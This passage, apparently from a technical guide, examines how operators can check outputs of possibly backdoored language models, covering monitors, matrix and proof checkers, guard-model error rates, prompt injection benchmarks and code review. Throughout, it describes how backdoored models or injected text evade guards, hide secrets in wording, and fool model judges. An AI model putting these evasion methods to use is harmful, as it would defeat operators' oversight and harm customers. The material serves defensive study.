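| No more than £500 in refunds per day | Yes | The monitor can keep a running total |
| No outside e-mail after reading a customer's record | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the assistant has read a record |
| Every customer eventually gets an answer | No | However long the wait, an answer might still come |
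| Replies reveal nothing about other customers | No | It depends on what the assistant would have said if their data had been different |

An output check can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. "Every customer gets an answer within an hour" is a safety property, because the failure is definite once an hour has passed without an answer. But stopping the assistant at that point would not produce the missing answer.

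The rule about other customers is even harder to check. Suppose the assistant can read a confidential record and tells somebody else, "Yes, that item is in stock." The reply leaks information if the assistant would have said no had the record been different, but it is harmless if the assistant would have given it whatever the record contained. The text is the same in both cases, so inspecting it can't show whether it leaks information. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced that term for rules that apply to a set of runs instead of to each run separately. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for checking such rules, which have to compare several runs.

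An operator can instead prevent the leak with a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. Schneider gives the example of a monitor that blocks all messages once a program has read a file. If messages are the only way out, the file's contents can't leave, but the monitor also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

Safety properties are also easy to combine, because several monitors running together enforce all of their rules. Blocking additional runs never breaks a safety property, but it can leak information. If a validator withholds a reply only when a customer is on a confidential fraud list, a customer who gets no reply can infer that she is on it.

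### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, and an operator can safely accept them from a model it distrusts once they pass the check. For example, a checker can limit the chance of accepting a wrong matrix product without knowing anything about its source, although nobody needs a language model to multiply matrices.

Suppose an untrusted program receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that it claims is their product. The usual method of multiplying them takes n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a quicker test in the 1970s. The checker picks a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 at random, and accepts C if

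A(Br) = Cr.

This takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is correct, the two sides always match. If it is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. Entry i of the vector Dr is then

D(i, j) × r(j) + (terms that don't involve r(j)).

Whatever the other terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of r(j) makes this zero. A wrong answer therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

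Here is a small case:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50].

If the program returns 51 instead of 50, the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) do not, so the checker catches it exactly half the time.

After k rounds with fresh random vectors, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty rounds bring this below one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full calculation. The program must not be able to predict the vectors, or it might construct a wrong answer that passes every round. The arithmetic must also be exact, because a checker that accepts rounding errors also accepts deliberate errors of the same size.

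In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended the idea to other problems. Their checker may question the untrusted program several times. It must almost always accept the answer if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject it if the answer to this input is wrong. It doesn't have to find errors on other inputs, so a dormant backdoor makes no difference. If the backdoor activates and produces a wrong answer, the checker is likely to reject that answer.

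One of their examples is deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. If the program's output is "same", the checker uses further queries to find the matching between points, then verifies each connection. If the output is "different", the checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its names, and runs the program to test whether the result matches the first network. If the networks do differ, a correct program's answer always fits the secret choice. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either one, so the program can only guess. A false claim that they differ again survives k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

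Machine-checked proofs remove even this small chance of error, assuming the checking software works. Proof assistants such as Lean have a small program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Users therefore don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, but they still have to trust the kernel and the hardware, and to make sure that the statement being proved is the one they intended.

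The statement being proved needs the most attention. Suppose an operator wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. If the compromised model writes both the statement and the proof, it can prove something true but useless to the operator.

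A proof about a program covers all of its runs, so it can even establish that the program leaks nothing. Schneider excludes theorem-provers from his class of monitors for this reason. But such proofs need an exact definition of a correct answer, and none exists for a sympathetic reply to a complaint or a fair summary of a contract.

### Judging text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines checks that allow or block a text based on its meaning. Its first case is programs, which many models can write. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Therefore, no check can correctly classify every program as malicious or harmless.

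The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also concerns checks that never make a mistake in either direction. A check can reject every program it can't prove harmless, but it will then reject some harmless programs too.

Their main theorem applies to texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

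- If a text is forbidden, so is any reversible transformation of it, such as an encrypted version, when the recipient can undo the transformation.
- The model can apply any transformation the user chooses.
- The checker doesn't know which transformations the recipient can undo.

Under these assumptions, the checker must allow either every text or none. Suppose it allows text a and forbids text b. Some reversible transformation turns b into a, and the recipient may know how to reverse it. In that case, a is a disguised version of b, and the checker should have forbidden a too. The same argument applies to every text the checker allows.

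Glukhov and colleagues considered a user who tells the model in the conversation what transformation to apply. A backdoored model might not need those instructions, because the attacker could have built the transformation in during training.

The theorem limits output checks less than it first appears to. Its third assumption often fails when the recipient is a tool. The operator knows how the refund tool interprets a request, and the tool won't treat £20 as a secret code for £20,000, so the checker can judge the request by its actual effect. The theorem also treats all disguised texts alike, however little they tell the recipient. Two people could agree that "yes" stands for a forbidden document, but the recipient would already need to have the document.

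Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that works even on checks that ignore meaning. An attacker requests several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. A check applied to one piece at a time would find nothing to reject. The attacker must know which pieces to request and how they fit together, which limits the attack when the recipient is a person. But a tool might combine permitted instructions into a forbidden action by itself. For example, repeated £50 refunds can add up to a forbidden amount undetected unless the monitor keeps a total across all conversations.

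Their results leave one strong option open. The operator can write a small set of permitted outputs in advance, examine each, and let the model choose only among them. Some can have blanks for details such as names and dates, which ordinary software fills in. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a disguised text is very unlikely to match one of these outputs. But the model can no longer produce anything its operator didn't anticipate.

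### Filters with limited computing time

Even if a text's harmfulness is well defined, recognising it may take too much computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved this for certain models using time-lock puzzles. Such a puzzle is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known version asks for the value of

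r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can calculate this quickly. Cryptographers believe that everyone else must square r repeatedly, t times in succession.

Their four main results about filters that accept or reject text each concern a specially constructed model:

| What the filter checks | Assumptions | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those that run much faster than the model |
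| Prompts | The model and the attacker share a secret key; one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist | All efficient filters |
| Prompts | The model has a public key that the attacker uses; public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters |
| Outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist; harm depends on a hidden puzzle's solution | All efficient filters, including some that run longer than the model |

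The results that involve keys matter most for backdoors. Ball and colleagues consider cooperation between a model and an attacker uncommon at present, but a backdoored model cooperates by design. Goldwasser and colleagues showed earlier that testers may be unable to find a trigger in advance. Ball and colleagues, who include Goldwasser, show that a filter may also be unable to recognise the trigger when it arrives.

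For outputs, they prove that any model M has an altered counterpart M′ whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from M's ordinary outputs. M′ hides a puzzle in its choice among many acceptable wordings. They define an output as harmful if the solution to its hidden puzzle is harmful.

This definition makes the theorem much narrower than the paper's conclusion that external filters can't make an AI system safe. The theorem proves that undetectable harm of this kind is possible, but doesn't prove that phishing links or dangerous commands are examples of it. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. No fixed rule would recognise that, and the theorem suggests that more computing power won't always help.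 But the construction also needs an output long and varied enough to hold a puzzle, so it doesn't work when the model can only choose between eight approved replies.

### How much each format lets through

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) examines how to run a program without letting it pass information to outsiders. Confinement matters because, as Lampson observed, a customer whose data leaks will generally see no sign of it.

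Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, summarises three routes by which information can leave a program. The program can use its declared output, write to storage that someone else can read, or signal through something never intended for communication, such as its response time. Isolating a model can close off storage and fixed response times can limit timing signals, but the declared output has to stay open for the model to be useful.

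Operators can still limit how much information the output carries. If a check accepts N different outputs, the model's choice among them can convey at most

log₂ N bits.

The bound holds however the attacker and the model have agreed to interpret the outputs, so the operator doesn't have to guess their code. It gives a simple way to rank formats:

| Output format | Acceptable outputs (N) | Maximum bits per response |
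|---|---|---|
| One fixed acknowledgement | 1 | 0 |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 |
| Refund of £1 to £50, in whole pounds | 50 | 5.6 |
| Refund of up to £50, in pence | 5,000 | 12.3 |
| 200 words, with four acceptable choices for each | 4²⁰⁰ | 400 |

Four choices per word is only an illustration, and real prose may allow more or fewer. Even so, one short reply could carry several sixteen-digit card numbers, at about 53 bits each. A model limited to yes or no would need at least 54 responses to convey one card number. The amount of information that can leak adds up across responses, so the operator should restrict the number of responses as well as their format.

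The operator also has to count every outcome the recipient can distinguish. If the validator rejects some answers and the customer can tell, a yes-or-no format has three outcomes and can carry almost 1.6 bits. Replacing every rejected answer with "no" brings the limit back to one bit.

How much a correctness check reduces this capacity depends on how many correct answers exist. Two matrices have only one product, so a model that must return it can't vary its answer, except for the tiny chance that a wrong answer passes the check. A theorem can have an enormous number of valid proofs, and a compromised model could return one that encodes a secret. If nobody needs to read the proof, the operator can discard it after checking and pass on only the fact that it was valid.

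A narrow output format protects secrets well, but it doesn't stop the model from giving the wrong answer within that format. The bit count measures how much information an output can carry, not the damage it can do, and a single bit is enough to approve a fraudulent loan or turn down a patient who needs treatment.

### Instructions in the prompt are not a check

Some operators try to control a model's output by writing rules into its prompt. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) explains why such rules can't provide the same kind of guarantee. It studies prompt injection through malicious text in documents and tool results.

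A defence might put markers around such text and tell the model to treat it only as data, but the model can still read it. Alpay and Alpay prove that this kind of defence leaves the channel open, which follows almost directly from their definitions. The operator's safety argument then depends on how often the model follows the malicious text. Removing the text supports a stronger argument, because the model would have to produce the forbidden output without it.

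They combine these cases in a single formula. Let q be the probability that malicious content reaches the model, p the probability that the model then proposes the forbidden output, and δ the highest probability that it does so without seeing the content. If an independent validator misses at most a fraction r of forbidden proposals, the risk that one takes effect is at most

r × [qp + (1 − q)δ].

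If q = 10%, p = 40%, δ = 0.1% and r = 1%, the risk is about 0.04%, roughly a hundredth of the risk without the validator.

Alpay and Alpay assume that nobody has altered the weights or the system prompt. If somebody has, the model may propose the forbidden output even if no malicious content reaches it. Under the compromised-model assumption, p and δ are both 1, so the expression in brackets equals 1 and the bound becomes r. Cleaning the input then contributes nothing, and safety depends entirely on the validator.

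The value of r may also be much higher than tests suggest. A guard model that misses 1% of typical harmful outputs might miss every output that an attacker has chosen to evade it. A correct rule against refunds above £50 doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks every refund above that amount.

The experiments used two small Qwen3 models and six settings, ranging from no defence to several combined. The attacks succeeded in 37.5% of 48 runs without a defence and in 43.8% with markers and a warning around the untrusted text, a difference of only three runs. In the tests of tool use, removing the forbidden tool's name from the text reduced the success rate from 93.8% to zero, but with only 16 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 17%. The experiments illustrate the difference between labelling and removal, but they are too small to establish how well either would work elsewhere.

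### A check that fails with the model

The bound r applies only if the validator keeps working when the model is compromised. Suppose a guard model misses 5% of harmful outputs. Adding a second guard would reduce this to 0.25% if the two made mistakes independently. If the second were a copy of the first, both would miss the same outputs and the miss rate would stay at 5%. Similarly, an attacker who can compromise a model and its validator through one component doesn't have to defeat them separately.

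| What the model and the check share | How one attack can defeat both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The backdoor also affects the guard's verdict | Use fixed rules, or a guard with different weights |
| Publisher | An intruder in the release process alters both models | Get the check from another supplier, or write it in-house |
| Prompt store | An intruder changes the assistant's instructions and the guard's | Keep the guard's instructions where the application can't write to them |
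| Evidence | The model falsely reports that a manager has approved a refund | Have the validator read the approval record itself |

Asking a model to review its own answer does not meet the first requirement. A guard fine-tuned from the same base model may not meet it either, since backdoors can survive fine-tuning. CodeWall's account of Lilli's writable prompts shows why a guard's instructions need separate storage.

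A shared conversation can also let one component interfere with another. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) studied the outside apps that users can connect to ChatGPT, whose number grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share the text that the model reads, with no separation between them and no record of which app added what. In tests on six ChatGPT models, a malicious app could add text that changed how the model used a legitimate one, in one case redirecting a hotel search to the wrong city. A guard model that read the same conversation would also receive the malicious text, so the operator should give a guard only the proposed output and whatever trusted records it needs to judge it.

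Making the guard as capable as the main model creates another problem. Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would ensure that such a guard was trustworthy, and why an operator with a trustworthy one would still use the untrusted model. A less capable guard avoids this problem but may not understand everything it has to judge. Fixed rules also avoid it, but they cover only harms that the operator can define exactly.

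Buying the two models from different companies doesn't make them fully independent, because both companies may have trained on the same public web pages, including any poisoned ones. A hand-written limit on refunds has no training data to poison, though the operator still has to protect its code and the records it uses.

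## Checking text, structured answers and code

Fixed rules work best on structured answers, because a program can compare each field with a record. A program has much less to compare in free text, so operators often rely on a second model to judge it. Code is in between, since software can analyse and run it but can't try every input. For each kind of output, the operator needs to know which harmful outputs would pass the checks if the model proposed whatever best served the attacker.

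### Structured answers

A structured answer is a set of named fields in a fixed format, such as a refund request with an order number and an amount. A schema lists the required fields and the type of each value, and can restrict a value to a range or a list. The validator should reject any field the schema doesn't mention, since another program might act on it. It should also pass on the values it has read, not the model's original text. If a field appears twice in that text, for example, the next program might read the copy the validator ignored.

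Suppose a company uses a model to read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments. A supplier has delivered 12 chairs at £40 and 3 desks at £95, and charges £25 for delivery. If v is the rate of value added tax, the amount due is

total = (1 + v) × (sum of quantity × price + delivery).

The furniture costs £765, delivery adds £25, and 20% tax on both adds £158, so the company owes £948. The schema requires a known supplier, at least one item, positive amounts in pounds and pence, and a total of at most £5,000.

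Suppose a backdoor activates and the model gives the total as £1,248. The answer is well formed and within the allowed range, so it passes the schema check. A program that recomputes the total gets £948 and rejects the model's answer.

A more careful attacker would also change the price of a chair to £65. The items and delivery then come to £1,090, and the total with tax is £1,308. The sums are now consistent, and only the company's own purchase order shows the agreed price of £40 per chair.

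| Model's output | Schema and range | Arithmetic | Company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct, total £948 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Total raised to £1,248 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Chairs raised to £65, total £1,308 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Correct amounts, attacker's bank account | Passes | Passes | Fails if the program checks the account |
| Accurate copy of an invoice for goods that never arrived | Passes | Passes | Fails if the program checks deliveries |

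The program must read these records itself instead of relying on the model's summary. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for components that accept the output of earlier ones without an independent check. A schema can make this mistake more likely because a tidy record looks already verified.

A check that accepts any total within 1% of the correct one also lets the model add £9.48 to this invoice, and nearly £9,500 over a thousand like it. The check should handle rounding to the nearest penny with a fixed rule instead of a percentage tolerance.

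It is safer still not to ask the model for anything that software can look up or calculate. Here the model could be required to output only the purchase order number, and ordinary software could look up the supplier, prices and bank account and calculate the total. A compromised model could still choose the wrong order or reject a valid invoice, but it couldn't invent an amount or a payee.

Recomputation doesn't help when the answer is a judgement. If the model scores complaints for urgency from 1 to 5, no record contains the right score, and a model that marks every complaint one point too low stays within the range. The operator might notice if the average score changed, but not if a backdoor affected only one customer. People can rescore a random sample, but a small one would probably miss that customer too.

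### Links and citations

A program can check particular parts of a written reply, but it can't verify everything in it. Links are often the most useful part to check, since they can lead a customer to a fraudulent page.

An allow-list accepts only addresses the operator has approved, so it can block malicious sites that nobody has reported yet. It would have blocked the attacker's links in the poisoned-template experiments, however persuasive the surrounding text was, provided the validator parsed the reply the way the customer's browser would.

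The validator should compare complete addresses where possible. Approving a whole site is risky if anyone can publish pages there, or if the site forwards visitors elsewhere. The last part of an address can also carry information, such as a customer's details, to whoever runs the site. If the reply displays an image from that address, the browser may send the information without a click. Operators can avoid these problems by having the model choose from a numbered list of links and ordinary software insert the address. The model can then send the customer only to approved pages, though it may still choose the wrong one.

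An attacker who can't use a link might use a phone or bank account number instead. Software should therefore insert these from the operator's records too, and the validator should reject any that the model writes.

Citations are harder to check because a real source may not support the claim. A program can confirm that the cited document exists and that it contains the quoted words. It has to fetch the document from the operator's own store, because the model could invent both the document and the quotation.

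Suppose the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days but excludes sale items. A customer who paid full price asks to return a coat, and the model refuses, quoting the sentence about sale items. The answer is wrong even though the document is real and the quotation is exact. Showing the customer the whole policy beside the answer would help a careful reader notice the error. A program could settle the question only by looking up what she paid and applying the rule, which would make the reply a structured answer again.

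### Measured error rates of guard models

For the rest of the text, many operators use a guard model. The most useful recent comparison comes from Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, who tested 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three works for a company that sells guards. Their test of output checks used 1,000 harmful responses and 300 harmless ones. These five systems had the highest detection rates:

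| Guard | Harmful responses caught | False alarms | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 |

Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are specialised guards, and the others are general models instructed to judge harmfulness. Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the two types within this group. An operator can therefore choose among them based on false alarms, speed and cost.

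The zeros in the table are limited evidence of the guard's accuracy. A guard that raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless responses would still have about a 22% chance of raising none in 300, and even a true rate of 1% would be hard to rule out. The researchers ran the test five times, but on the same responses, so the repeats don't show how the guard would treat new ones. They also used only clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases, and borderline ones are likely to produce more mistakes.

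Other tests give much worse results. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared general models with four older guards on the same items. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, missed 34.5% of harmful items and raised false alarms on 4.8% of harmless ones. ShieldGemma missed about half and raised false alarms on 3.8%. WildGuard missed only 10.9% but raised false alarms on 13.1%. On average, the general models missed 18.2% and raised false alarms on 32.9%, far more than any of the guards.

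These figures depend partly on the guard's threshold, since a stricter setting catches more but also raises more false alarms. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers specialised subjects, compares guards at fixed false-alarm rates. At a 1% rate, Llama Guard 3 caught between 21% and 67% of harmful material, depending on the subject and on whether it was judging prompts or responses. At 5%, it caught between 40% and 82%. An operator in a specialised field therefore can't assume that a guard will perform as well there as on a general benchmark.

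Operators who test guards on their own examples should also check which model wrote the examples. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a Mistral guard scored about 97%, well ahead of the others. An uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic examples, and the researchers suspected that the guard was detecting a style common to Mistral models. After another model paraphrased the examples, the Mistral guard's score fell to 94%, while no other guard's score changed materially.

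All these benchmarks test for recognisable kinds of harm, such as hate speech, help with weapons or encouragement of self-harm. A false statement about the shop's returns policy isn't one of them. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that guards are meant to classify harmful intent and types of content, not to check facts.

### Guards and models that were really backdoored

No published test appears to show how often guard models catch harmful outputs from a model that was actually backdoored. The closest evidence comes from *UniGuardian* (2025), in which Lin, Lao and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 52,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. When triggered, the backdoor made the model politely refuse to answer. They then measured how well several detectors distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

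Llama Guard 3 scored between 0.48 and 0.50 in every test, and OpenAI's moderation service scored about 0.50. Another guard, Granite Guardian, scored between 0.13 and 0.29, so it tended to rate triggered cases as safer than clean ones. The guards clearly failed here, but these results don't show that they would miss a dangerous payload, because a polite refusal isn't in any of the harm categories they look for. Such a refusal can still help an attacker who wants to make the assistant useless.

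Lin and colleagues also built a detector of their own, which looks for signs of a trigger. It hides a few words of the prompt at a time and measures how much this changes the model's predictions for each token of its original reply. Write L(i, j) for the model's raw scores for token j with the i-th group of words hidden, and L(0, j) for its scores with the full prompt. For a reply of k tokens, the detector calculates

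Sᵢ = (1/k) Σ [σ(L(i, j)) − σ(L(0, j))]²,

where σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. If hiding one group of words has a far larger effect than hiding the others, that group may contain the trigger. The detector scored between 0.94 and nearly 1.00 on the backdoored models.

The detector works best when the trigger is a few specific words. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't designed for attacks that rewrite the whole prompt in another style. It would probably also miss a trigger based on input length, because it hides words by replacing them with markers, which leaves the length roughly unchanged.

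*ConfGuard* (2025) describes another detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the probabilities the model assigns to its own output. Both methods rely on numbers the suspect weights produce. An attacker who controls training could try to keep those numbers looking normal, so the methods are useful for finding known kinds of backdoor but can't guarantee detection.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and claims a false-positive rate of zero. As with the guards, the reliability of that figure depends on how many clean outputs the researchers tested.

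The guard may itself have a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports experiments on safety classifiers that researchers had trained and deliberately backdoored. With the planted triggers, three of the classifiers labeled 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts as safe. In a fourth, 97% of the random strings tried had the same effect, so an attacker would hardly have needed the trigger. Operators should therefore check a guard's origin and files as carefully as the main model's.

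### How many alarms to expect

Even a good guard can produce far more false alarms than real ones, because harmful responses are rare. The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose a deployment produces a million responses and a backdoor has triggered in 100 of them. The guard catches 90% of harmful responses and raises false alarms on 0.5% of harmless ones. Then:

- it catches 100 × 0.9 = 90 triggered responses
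- it misses the other 10
- it raises 999,900 × 0.005, or about 5,000, false alarms.

About one alarm in 57 is real. At two minutes each, a person would need about 170 hours to review them all. If the guard instead blocks flagged responses automatically, customers don't receive about 5,000 legitimate replies.

The same calculation with published error rates gives worse results:

| Source of the error rates | Triggered responses caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million | Alarms for each real one |
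|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical guard | 90 | 5,000 | 57 |
| Ministral 3B, Waibl and colleagues | 96 | 69,000 | 720 |
| Llama Guard 3, *Safety-Flag* | 66 | 48,000 | 730 |
| WildGuard, *Safety-Flag* | 89 | 131,000 | 1,470 |

These are rough estimates, because a shop's ordinary replies may be easier or harder to classify than the harmless items in a benchmark. They also depend on the guard catching triggered responses as often as it caught the harmful items in its test.

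Operators can reduce false alarms by using the guard only where a bad response could do serious damage. Suppose only 20,000 of the million responses propose a refund, including all 100 triggered ones. The hypothetical guard then catches 90 triggered responses and raises about 100 false alarms, so nearly half its alarms are real. The other 980,000 responses go without this check, which is reasonable only if the operator has correctly judged which responses could do serious damage.

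### Why the misses are not random

The calculation above assumes that each triggered response has the same 10% chance of getting past the guard. This assumption is usually wrong for a backdoor, because the attacker chose the payload before the guard checked it.

A benchmark's detection rate is an average over many kinds of harmful output. If wₖ is the share of kind k in the benchmark and dₖ is how often the guard catches it, the published rate is

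D = Σ wₖdₖ.

Suppose a benchmark contains ten kinds in equal numbers, and the guard always catches nine of them but never the tenth. Its published detection rate is 90%. If an attacker uses only the tenth kind, the guard misses all 100 triggered responses instead of the 10 that this rate implies. The operator would see about 5,000 false alarms and no real ones, much as if the deployment had no backdoor.

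Many guards have public weights, so an attacker can download one and search for payloads it misses without alerting anybody. Some weaknesses are common to many guards. When Waibl and colleagues tested how well systems detect disguised harmful prompts, the median system caught only 11.6% of those drawn as pictures made of text characters. The test covered prompts, and results for a model's replies might differ, but it shows that detection of one format can fall far below a guard's overall rate.

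An attacker may not even need to disguise the harmful output. *ConfGuard* describes backdoors in which ordinary words from users trigger propaganda or misinformation. A reply that steers customers towards one supplier, or gives them a slightly wrong deadline, can look like a normal answer. Making the guard better at detecting recognisably harmful text would do little to stop such replies.

### Model judges that read untrusted text

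A response can also influence the guard or judge that reads it. Gros and Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested how easily text can manipulate a model evaluating it (*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, 2026).

Seven models served as judges on three tasks. In the simplest task, the judge received a school mathematics problem, the correct answer and a candidate's response, and had to decide whether the response was correct. The attacker submitted text with no solution in it and succeeded if the judge marked it correct.

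Three other models searched for such text. In each search, the attacking model proposed a string, received its success rate against the judge on 20 problems, and tried to improve it over seven rounds. The researchers then tested the best string, unchanged, on 60 new problems, so the attacker couldn't adapt it to each question.

The researchers also varied how they presented the candidate's response. One version put everything in a single message, while another moved the judge's instructions to the system prompt and warned it not to trust the response. A third presented the response as the result of a tool call, which models are supposed to treat as having no authority. For the mathematics task, the average attack success rates were:

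| Judge | Single message | Separate instructions and a warning | Simulated tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 2% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 65% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 36% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 52% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 36% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 81% | 100% |

Gros and Gleave had expected the simulated tool result to protect the judge. They compared versions with and without it 60 times across all three tasks. It made attacks more successful in 29 comparisons and less successful in one, with no clear difference in the rest. They suggest that models learn to trust tool results during training because search results and program outputs are usually accurate. Many of the successful strings claimed that an earlier process had verified the answer.

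The warning helped GPT-5.4 a great deal on this task but made little difference to GPT-5.4-mini. The type of question also mattered. When judges had to choose the better of two responses, attacks on the versions without a tool result succeeded at most 19% of the time, partly because the attacker didn't know which position its text would occupy, so a string that always favoured one position could work in only about half the cases. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering reduced the success of attacks through simulated tool results to 27%, but the researchers reused strings found against the faster setting instead of searching for new ones.

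Some attacks on a third task, which asked for a score from 1 to 10, exploited the program that read the judge's verdict. The program took the first score it found in the judge's text. If the response being judged got the judge to repeat a high score before giving its real verdict, the program recorded the high score. Taking the last score instead could greatly reduce these attacks' success rate. Requiring a reply that contains only the score, and rejecting anything else, would be safer still.

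None of these judges was evaluating a backdoored model. But an attacker who controls a model's weights could train it to add text that fools a judge, which is plausible because one string works on many unseen questions. The search needed only the judge's replies, not its weights. A judge is less exposed if it receives only particular fields from the response, such as a number or a choice from a list.

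### A second model from an independent source

A guard looks for signs of harm. An operator can also give the same question to a second model and compare the answers. This can expose errors that look harmless, because the second model only has to answer correctly and doesn't need to detect an attack.

The poisoned templates described earlier cut the average accuracy of 18 models on factual questions from 90% to 15%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how well comparison might work. Suppose the second model is clean, is also right 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently. On ordinary questions, both models are right in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases, so up to 19% of answers go to a person for review. On triggered questions, both are right in only 0.15 × 0.9, or 13.5%, of cases. A wrong answer from the compromised model passes only if the second model makes the same mistake,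 which can happen in at most 0.85 × 0.1, or 8.5%, of triggered cases, and in far fewer if the models' mistakes vary.

Unlike a guard's published detection rate, this doesn't depend on how harmful the payload looks. But reviewing up to 19% of ordinary answers would be far too expensive for a busy shop. The method suits rare, important decisions, or narrow questions that both models nearly always answer correctly.

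The second model must answer before it sees the first one's reply, or it may simply agree. It should also come from a different source and have its instructions stored separately, as a guard should. Using a second supplier means sending customers' data to another company.

A program can easily check whether two models' answers match if they are numbers, dates or choices from a list. Paragraphs from two uncompromised models will almost never match word for word, so a person or another model has to decide whether they mean the same thing, and a model doing this can be manipulated. Comparison also works poorly when several answers are acceptable. If one model recommends a hotel near the station and the other recommends one near the beach, the difference doesn't show that either model is compromised.

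### Analysing and testing code

Code can pass all its author's tests and still contain a flaw that an attacker can exploit later. Earlier experiments, including Paxton-Fear's and *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write such code. The available checks are the ones programmers already use, but most were designed to find accidental flaws.

Static analysis examines code without running it. For example, it can follow a value from a web form through the program and warn if the value ends up inside a database command. It can also enforce absolute rules, such as a ban on particular functions. It is weaker at finding missing code, such as a check that a visitor is logged in, because no single line is wrong.

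Tests can catch that kind of omission. For example, a test can request the administrator's page without logging in, and if it receives the page instead of a refusal, it has found the flaw. As with the statement of a proof, the important tests must not come from the model that wrote the code, since it could leave out the case that matters.

Like acceptance tests for models, code tests examine only the inputs that somebody chose. An access check that fails for one particular username would pass any test that didn't use that username. Tools that record which lines the tests have run can help by identifying untested lines to review, but they can miss a hidden condition that is part of a line the tests do run.

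Most programs also depend on packages that other people have written. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-assisted programming, cites research showing that models recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker could register one of these names and publish malicious code under it. A compromised model could also recommend the attacker's package directly. The remedy is a list of approved packages, with the exact version and digest of each. A program can enforce this list completely, but must check it before installation, since some packages run code as they install.

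| Check | What it handles well | What a compromised model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns, banned functions | Leave out a necessary check, or write a flaw that no rule describes |
| Independent tests | Behaviour that the tests cover | Misbehave on inputs that nobody tests |
| Approved package list | Unknown or altered packages | Use an approved package unsafely |
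| Human review | Code that doesn't fit its purpose | Hide a small flaw in a large, plausible change |

Human reviewers can ask why a piece of code is there, which the other checks can't do. But Jha and colleagues cite a study in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code while feeling more confident that it was secure. They also cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications built largely by prompting a model. Reviewers therefore have to distinguish a deliberate flaw from many accidental ones, and may never learn which kind they have found. For the operator, finding a flaw matters more than knowing whether it was deliberate, since the same repair removes it in either case.

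Review also has to happen before the code can do harm. Jha and colleagues distinguish coding agents by what a person still approves. An agent that runs commands can affect the developer's machine before anyone has read its code. A more autonomous agent presents only the finished change, and by then a flaw may already have reached shared systems.

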